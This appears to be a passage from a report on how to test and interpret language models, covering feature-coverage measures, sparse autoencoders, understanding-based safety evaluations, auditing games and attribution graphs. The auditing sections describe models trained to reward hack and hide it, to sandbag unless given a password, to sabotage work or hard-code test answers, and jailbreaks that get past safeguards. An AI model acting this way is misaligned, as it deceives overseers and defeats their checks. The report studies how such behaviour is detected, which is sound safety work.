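The basic measure is the share of directions that the tests activate strongly:

safety feature coverage = (number of directions with f_j(x) > 5 on some test x) / 64

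Five more measures follow the same approach, and several resemble older neuron measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that were among the two most active on at least one test |
| Feature intensity coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each direction's range into ten |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions that both exceed 2.5 on the same test, out of 2,016 |
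| Semantic cluster coverage | Groups of similar calibration prompts, out of 32, that are the nearest group to at least one test |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Groups that are nearest to at least one test lying more than 8 from their centre |

Because the calibration prompts are all harmful, the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another. These differences could be in subject or only in wording. Wei and colleagues describe five of the 64 directions, with themes such as self-harm and home-made weapons. PCA also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. The formula counts only positive values, so reversing a direction changes which prompts cover it.

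### What the RACC experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested three open models (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5) with about 7 billion weights each. They took harmful prompts from two collections, SorryBench (44 categories of harm) and ORBench-Toxic (ten). They made four kinds of addition to a plain set of prompts and measured the percentage rise in coverage. The table compares the average of the six RACC measures with the average of five neuron measures.

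| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More harmful prompts, chosen at random | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts greatly raise neuron coverage but hardly affect RACC, which is an advantage for testing safeguards. RACC does much less well at separating successful jailbreaks, which get past the model's safeguards, from other harmful prompts. For Vicuna on SorryBench, adding jailbreaks and adding random harmful prompts each raised RACC by 7.6%. When Wei and colleagues later varied the settings of the first three measures on Vicuna, the random harmful prompts raised coverage more than the jailbreaks in 21 of 24 results, although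 the researchers write that the jailbreaks consistently raised it more.

RACC responds to variety. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, going from two categories of harm to ten raised it by 52%, while the neuron measures rose by 1%. When RACC was calibrated on two categories and tested on prompts from two others, coverage was 25% lower than for prompts from the calibration categories. Coverage therefore depends on the subject of the prompts, but the calibration set limits which gaps it can reveal. If that set contains nothing about self-harm, a tester may reach full coverage without testing self-harm. The runway-sign reader's list of conditions had the same weakness when it left out lit signs.

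Even harmless prompts can raise the score a lot. In one case study, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 directions at once and so covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total.

### Finding gaps in benchmarks and training data

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use sparse autoencoders to examine benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. They add up a concept's activation over a benchmark and divide by the average for all concepts, so a score of 1 means average coverage.

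For Llama-3.1-8B, 314 concepts were missing from a set of ten benchmarks. One was "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", and another concerned regulatory compliance. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts, though many of the missing concepts were irrelevant to the benchmark's purpose. The researchers also found little coverage of compilers and computer security in SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. SWE-Bench's source material confirms this gap, since none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

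The method can't reveal a concept that the model lacks. The two-unit sensor network doesn't represent the cap at 2 in any form, so feature coverage would miss its fault just as neuron coverage did.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, go a step further and write new texts to fill the gaps. They work on training data, and define coverage as:

feature coverage = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in a large reference collection)

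A language model decides which features are relevant to the task. For each missing feature, a generator writes a few texts from the feature's description. The researchers pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that does so weakly, and show both to the generator as examples. They keep only the new texts that activate the feature above a set level. Feature coverage correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's performance. For instruction following, 2,000 of these texts worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method.

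This is good evidence that features capture useful variety in training data. A tester could generate test prompts in the same way, but the benefit might not carry over. Li and colleagues could check whether the trained model improved, while a tester needs to know whether the new prompts expose failures.

### Different autoencoders give different lists

A coverage percentage needs a fixed list of parts to count. For a program, that list can be the lines of its source code, but a neural network's list of features depends on which autoencoder the tester trains.

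*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2, a small, older model. The larger autoencoders had features for information that the smaller ones missed. They also merged several concepts into single features, because training rewards having fewer features active at once. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

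A larger autoencoder can merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. For example, a small autoencoder might have six features, for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the tests are a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle, coverage is 100% with the small autoencoder and 33% with the larger one. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also depends on how a programmer writes the code, but that code is part of the product. An autoencoder is only a measuring tool, so a developer could raise the percentage without changing the model by choosing a smaller autoencoder.

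Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features each on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the two shared only 30% of their features. For such comparisons, researchers pair features one to one and require their directions to be similar. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions, for both the encoder and the decoder.

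*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about features that change from one autoencoder training run to the next. The features that reappear across runs carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features also reflect structure that recurs across runs, but each autoencoder divides that structure into different features.

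A tester could therefore train several autoencoders and count only the features that recur. This would make the coverage percentage more repeatable, but it might remove rare concepts that matter for safety. Autoencoders can also miss rare concepts in the first place. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four designs of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. Testers using such a list could report 100% coverage while missing most of the model's concepts.

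### Features that do not respond to their concept

A feature can stay inactive even when the tests include its concept, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. One cause is absorption. Since every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". A hundred tests about pigs would then leave the mammal feature uncovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe a feature for words starting with S that might fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them.

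Bal found some features that never respond. In an artificial network that represented 22 known concepts, each concept had a feature pointing in almost exactly the right direction. But in a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of those 22 features stayed off whenever their concept was present, so removing them had no effect on the output. In a well-trained autoencoder, two did. On GPT-2, Bal matched features to seven concepts and found one feature that never responded. These numbers are small and mostly come from a toy network. But no test about the concept could cover such a feature, and a tester who didn't know this would keep looking for such a test.

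Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples that activate the feature. A stronger check also uses near misses, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but should not activate the feature.

### Whether anyone can tell a good autoencoder from a bad one

A reviewer might try to avoid these problems by requiring a good autoencoder. SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark of autoencoder quality, has eight measures, including how well a single feature identifies a known concept and how accurately a language model can predict when a feature will be active. Karvonen and colleagues applied them to more than 200 autoencoders and found that those scoring better on the usual training measures did not reliably perform better in practice.

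The quality measures have problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that in some settings two of them gave lower scores as training went on, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the four by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

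Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders in which some parts stayed random or close to random. A language model could predict the activity of their features almost as well as for normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90. The partly random autoencoders also performed about as well as normal ones when used to edit the knowledge of the network being studied, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. High scores on these measures therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

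*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a firmer test, using artificial data built from 16,384 known features. None of the five autoencoder designs tested recovered the features perfectly, and the one that came closest was poor at reconstruction. The benchmark can help a developer reject a bad design, but it can't qualify an autoencoder for a particular language model, because nobody has the true list of that model's features.

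### What an uncovered feature would require

Some explanations for unrun code also apply to uncovered features. If no test activates a "polite refusal" feature and the written requirements cover refusals, a test is missing. If the requirements don't cover refusals, they probably should.

The remedies for unnecessary code don't work for learned features. A company that sells a contract assistant doesn't need the model's concept of football, but it can't delete the concept as it would delete dead code. It also can't ensure that the concept never becomes active, since users can type anything. Some gaps in coverage come from the autoencoder, through merging, absorption or a wrong label, and the tester has to rule these out before writing a test. If tests left just 1% of 131,072 features inactive, the tester would have to investigate 1,311 gaps.

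Activating a feature is also weaker evidence than running a line of code. A refusal feature may be active while the model refuses a dangerous request, refuses a harmless one, or explains what a refusal is. A correct response in one of these cases is little evidence that the model will respond correctly in the others. Feature coverage is more useful for raising questions about the test plan than as a percentage to reach.

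A developer who can run only a fixed number of tests would also want to know whether choosing them for feature coverage finds more real failures than choosing them at random. The closest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who used RACC to rank batches of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how early the successful attacks appeared. RACC averaged 0.66 and the neuron measures averaged 0.56. A random order should score about 0.5, but the researchers did not test one. The attacks also came from the same collection as the calibration prompts, which probably helped RACC.

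Ren and colleagues compared neuron measures with random changes to texts and found a modest gain. Neither Bohacek and colleagues nor Li and colleagues reports a similar comparison for tests chosen by feature coverage. In a fair comparison, both sets of tests would come from the same varied pool, people would confirm the failures, and repeated examples of one fault would count only once. It would also need several autoencoders of different sizes, trained from different random starts, because any gain might depend on which list of features the tester uses.

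## How a claim to understand a model can be tested

A tester can count the learned features that a set of prompts activates without being able to explain any of the model's answers. Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) proposes that assessors test for the explanation too. They would judge whether the developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The argument has five steps:

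1. Behavioural tests work fairly well for abilities. If developers train a model directly on a task, a model that was holding back will find it hard to continue, because the training penalises poor answers.
2. They work less well for aims. A model with harmful aims can give the same answers as a well-behaved one, which leaves the training nothing to correct.
3. To detect such a model, an assessor has to outwit a capable opponent that is trying to pass. Developers who stop those aims from forming may never face that opponent, so prevention could be easier than detection.
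4. If passing behavioural tests comes to mean being safe, companies will have little reason to work on prevention.
5. Assessors should therefore also examine why the developers believe the model is safe, and demand more understanding as models become more capable.

Hubinger would keep behavioural tests alongside this proposal, and calls it only plausible that prevention may be easier. Developers who think they have prevented harmful aims still need a way to check that they succeeded. The proposal is to check their reasons for thinking so, which depends on whether an assessor can tell good reasons from bad ones.

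The post sets two requirements for such a test, and Hubinger adds the last one below in a later comment:

- It should not prescribe a method. Interpretability is one way to gain understanding, but a sound account of why the training produces a safe model should also count.
- It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, ideally with a bar that rises with the model's abilities.
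- It should concern the worst case, not average performance on a narrow set of inputs.

Hubinger knows of no test that meets all three. The comments contain two partial measures. Developers could show that they can remove a fault purely by deleting training data, which would be evidence that they know what the model learned from each example. Retraining a leading model to demonstrate this would be very expensive. Developers could also explain every failure after it happens, but that is enough only while failures are recoverable.

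### Predicting behaviour in advance

Someone who understands the two-unit sensor network can predict that it will output 3 for readings of 3 and 0. Prediction alone is an inadequate test of understanding, though, because people can also predict a model's behaviour well without understanding it. Hubinger points out that they could study the web text that a language model learned to imitate, or train a similar model and watch what it does.

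Predictions that succeed on ordinary inputs may also fail on a dangerous one. A model might misbehave only when its input contains something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Assessors could ask for harder predictions, such as the effect of switching off part of the network, which nobody can work out from web text alone. But they could check these predictions only on inputs they have.

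In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used prediction to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. They collected odd replies to a large set of prompts, most of them from real users, and changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, as someone who had blamed the names would have predicted.

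The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main target models. They didn't improve the predictions of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The output of one tool, which describes activity in ordinary sentences, included that link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

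The researchers barred tools that alter a model's activity, because using one would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. Their result therefore does not cover those tools, or methods that trace the model's weights.

An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues also supports Hubinger's doubts about prediction. They trained two small models on records of how prompt changes had affected each model's answers. A model trained on the other's records learned, from examples of behaviour alone, to predict the other model's behaviour as well as that model could predict its own.

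An assessor should also check whether asking the model would work as well as looking inside it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small open model to answer yes or no using hidden rules. Each rule depended on one to four of ten listed facts, such as a car's colour and year. A third of the copies also learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. A predictor built from two other language models received ten of a copy's decisions and predicted 90 more.

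| Extra information for the predictor | Models that explain truthfully | Models with no explanation | Models that explain falsely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each fact pushed the model towards its answer. With truthful models, it raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but simply asking the model raised it by 8.8. A study that didn't test asking the model would have credited the tool with information that asking could have provided. When the models gave false explanations, asking them lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while the tool still raised it by 3.7. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching's scores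 depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the rule. Scores from the less useful tools either depended more on which fact it was or depended on neither factor.

These percentages should also be compared with a baseline. A program that copied the answer from the most similar of the ten examples scored about 65% without any understanding. When the rules used four facts and the model gave no explanation, the language-model predictors all scored between 56% and 61%. Always giving a model's more common answer could score up to 60%.

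### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. Researchers replace the activity of the other parts with activity recorded on different inputs, then check whether the network performs as well as before.

Hubinger objects that this test can show that the listed parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that they are necessary. An explanation that lists the whole network leaves nothing to replace, so the output cannot change and the explanation passes even though it is uninformative. According to a reply to the post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was trying to fix this by penalising larger explanations and requiring that an adversary could not change the result much by putting back parts the explanation had dismissed.

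The choice of test inputs causes a different problem, as the four-unit sensor network shows. Hidden units h1 and h2 measure the gap between the readings, and h3 and h4 measure how far the gap exceeds 2. The network subtracts h3 and h4 to cap the output. Suppose an engineer claims that only h1 and h2 matter, and tests the claim on readings between 0 and 1. On these readings h3 and h4 are always zero, so replacing their values on one test input with their values from another does not change the output.

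| Readings | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Real output | Output if only h1 and h2 matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The explanation is faithful on every test but wrong on readings of 5 and 0. Redwood's remedy would not help. A size penalty favours this explanation over the correct one, which lists all four units, and an adversary limited to the same readings would find that restoring h3 and h4 has no effect.

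In this case the missing units make the network safer than the engineer thinks. If the network had instead learned to add h3 and h4, it would output 8 on readings of 5 and 0, and the same explanation would pass the same tests. Hubinger suggests running causal scrubbing on the entire training distribution to reduce this risk, but doubts that doing so would eliminate it. The sensor network's training readings also stop at 1, so they don't include a reading of 5.

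### Compact proofs

Researchers can avoid relying on sampled inputs by turning an explanation into a proof. Someone who knows how the four-unit network works can prove its limit with two cases, while a program that tries every on-off combination of its units may need 16. The compact proofs method uses this difference to grade explanations. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

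Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their understanding of 151 very small transformers. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The researchers found that the networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, then copy the numbers they attend to. They used this account to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Where the account left something unexplained, the programs used the worst case for accuracy.

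| What the proof uses | Approximate calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the network: run all 17 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running the model on every input gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding, so an assessor who looked only at the guarantee would reward brute force. The assessor also has to consider the length of the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

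The guaranteed accuracy falls because the explanation is incomplete. A network contains small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for them combining in the most harmful way possible. Two of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right. Gross and colleagues identify this problem as a key obstacle. It would be worse in a larger network, where unexplained errors pass through many more parts.

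Compact proofs partly meet Hubinger's worst-case requirement, since they assume the worst about every unexplained part. But the guarantee in this study is an average over inputs. A minimum accuracy of 95.3% allows failures on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million possible inputs, which could include a rare dangerous one.

The account of copying has a similar weakness. It becomes unreliable for numbers up to about 6. All four numbers are that small in only about 1 in 7,000 random inputs, so this hardly affects the average, but it would affect every input to a product that handled only small numbers.

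### Auditing games with people

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden property in a model and another tries to find it. In the best-known example, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* dates to March 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers are scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

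Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and none of them could play again once they knew the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the same model to an AI agent that could start afresh each time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent found the model's objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

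A second agent, built to provoke worrying behaviour in many conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The UK AI Security Institute made its auditing game harder by including innocent models designed to look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models. The red team had trained two of them to hide their abilities (sandbagging) unless a prompt contained a password. The other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models.

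The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could now also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, which supports Hubinger's claim that hidden abilities are relatively easy to bring out. However, it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. The training may also work less well on models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal than on models that respond to a password.

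Anthropic had more success with an easier auditing game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade the audit, and added two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenario descriptions. A researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours.

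The automated auditor's report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to interpret.

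This audit relied on conversations and the models' written reasoning, so a correct verdict did not require knowing how the models worked internally. An auditor can succeed in this kind of test by observing a model misbehave.

### Comparing tools on planted behaviours

AuditBench, a larger test, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others.

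An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour, so the scoring was generous.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
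| A helper that writes the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's audit tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that need this access helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone.

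In one case, some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific laws. An agent testing one version found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, when the agent used its features for regulation to choose questions. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that wrote the start of the model's replies.

In other cases the tool produced relevant evidence and the agent failed to use it. For one model, sparse autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and did not discover that the model was hard-coding answers to pass tests. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool that reveals good evidence does not necessarily make an investigator more successful.

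*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results than every earlier method on AuditBench. An introspection adapter is a component added to a model and trained to make it describe the behaviours it learned in later training. An auditor who uses one can identify a behaviour correctly without learning how the model produces it.

Hubinger's broader objection is that auditing games evaluate tools, not anyone's understanding of a particular model. Finding planted behaviours in 56 models shows that a team's tools can work, but not that the team understands the model it wants to release, which may have a different kind of fault.

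The planted faults may also be unusually easy to see. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the current conversation. For example, auditors have found a model's secret word by looking for concepts that were active before its reply but absent from the prompt. In the random-number case, the cause was already in the prompt, so no concept from outside it stood out. This may be why the same kinds of tools help in auditing games but did not help predict natural behaviour.

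### Development explainability in aviation

EASA also asks developers to show understanding, under what it calls development explainability. Its 2024 concept paper has them list everyone other than the system's users who will need explanations, such as engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Objective EXP-02 then requires developers to describe what each group needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the "absence of unintended behaviours".

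Structural coverage helps with that last goal in ordinary software, where the developer has to account for any code the tests missed. EXP-03 requires developers to identify and document methods of explanation, either for the whole network or for individual outputs, but it doesn't specify how accurate the explanations must be. EASA's definition of explainability does call for reliable information, but a developer could document a method that produces plausible pictures without knowing whether they are faithful.

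EASA calls its examples of methods illustrative, because most apply to networks that process images and the research is still changing. They include finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an output. Leaving the choice of method to the developer fits Hubinger's first requirement. EASA expects its demands to depend mainly on how critical the system is, while Hubinger would make demands stricter as the model's abilities grow. Explanations do not replace the checks on data, training and performance, because EASA considers explainability impractical without confidence in the model's intended behaviour.

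A developer could strengthen this evidence by testing explanations as Karvonen and colleagues did. Suppose a saliency map suggests that the runway-sign reader relies on the letters, not the grass behind the sign. The developer would predict that changing the letters alters the answer and that changing the grass does not, then make both changes in many pictures and report how often each prediction was right. The pictures would have to include fog, dusk and lit signs. If they all showed unlit signs in clear daylight, the explanation could pass every test and still be wrong in other conditions, as happened with the four-unit network.

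## How much of a model current interpretability methods explain

When researchers report that they can explain 80% of a language model, they could be referring to any of three measurements. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

- **Reconstruction** is how closely a method can rebuild the activity inside the model.
- **Replacement** is how often the model still gives the same output when the rebuilt activity takes the place of the original.
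- **Insight** is the share of inputs for which a person ends up with a satisfying account of how the model reached its output.

### An attribution graph, step by step

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes from one prompt to one word of output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In the first example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

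A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and processing layers, which work on the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build a graph from them:

1. **Train a substitute.** The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the processing layers using learned features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder instead takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.
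2. **Fit it to the prompt.** They run the prompt, copy the original model's attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's. The corrected substitute now gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
3. **Calculate the connections.** The strength of a connection is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight that links it to the second. A feature with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature's input.
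4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only those with the most influence on the output.
5. **Label and group.** People name the remaining features and group those with related meanings.
6. **Test.** The researchers change the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that push the model to name a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

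So far this describes only the substitute. The researchers then suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself. This weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model's answer changed to other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento".

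This is good evidence that Texas is an intermediate step on this prompt, because the researchers chose their groups of features before measuring the effects, and an intervention based on a wrong account would have been unlikely to produce California's capital. The test is too coarse, though, to check a graph's much finer predictions. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, and they try the change at different layers and keep the layer with the largest effect.

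### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure does not estimate how often the method would work on users' requests. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The other two measurements come from the same project, but partly from a different model:

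| Measurement | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error of the largest substitute | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same most likely next token after replacement | 50% of test prompts | |
| Prompts with satisfying insight | | about 25% |

Replacement is the harder test because a small error in one layer changes the input to the next. The 50% figure also depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the model predicted the right word with less than 80% confidence, which left out words that were easy to predict.

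Individual graphs are given two scores, completeness and replacement. Completeness is the share of the input to the important features that comes from other features or the prompt rather than from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, completeness is 0.80 however long the path is, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. A reviewer who is told that a graph is "80% complete" should therefore also ask for its replacement score.

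Cutting a graph down to a readable size also lowers its completeness. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 features and other nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so outside researchers can check such scores. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an independent researcher automated the grouping of features for two prompts about capitals. The simplified graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, so nearly half of the influence passed through error terms even on this well-studied kind of question.

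Some graphs miss the interesting part of the computation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, its graph shows that it chose B because a feature marks B as the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This is a problem for safety assessors because people often disguise requests to get past a model's safeguards.

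### When a different mechanism gives the same output

A substitute can also match the model's output while computing it differently. A program that finds the larger of two sensor readings and subtracts the smaller gives the same answer as the two-unit network for every pair of readings, so its replacement score would be 100%. But the network computes both differences and discards the negative one. Switching off the second hidden unit reveals the mismatch. With readings of 0.4 and 0.9, the network then outputs 0, which can't be predicted from the larger-minus-smaller description.

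Ameisen and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a language model. They drew the graph for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" with two kinds of substitute. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed those steps into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain that the original model may contain, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

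To measure the mismatch, the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long sequence of steps.

### Descriptions in plain language

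A trained reader usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method whose results anyone can read. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activity at one token in one layer and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original, and the researchers report the result as:

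variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activity) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

The score was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Before its main training, the verbaliser was trained to summarise the text the model had just read, and that alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A substantial part of the score can therefore come from describing what the model has read, without revealing what the model does with it.

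The descriptions often contain invented details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. The rate of checkable false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens.

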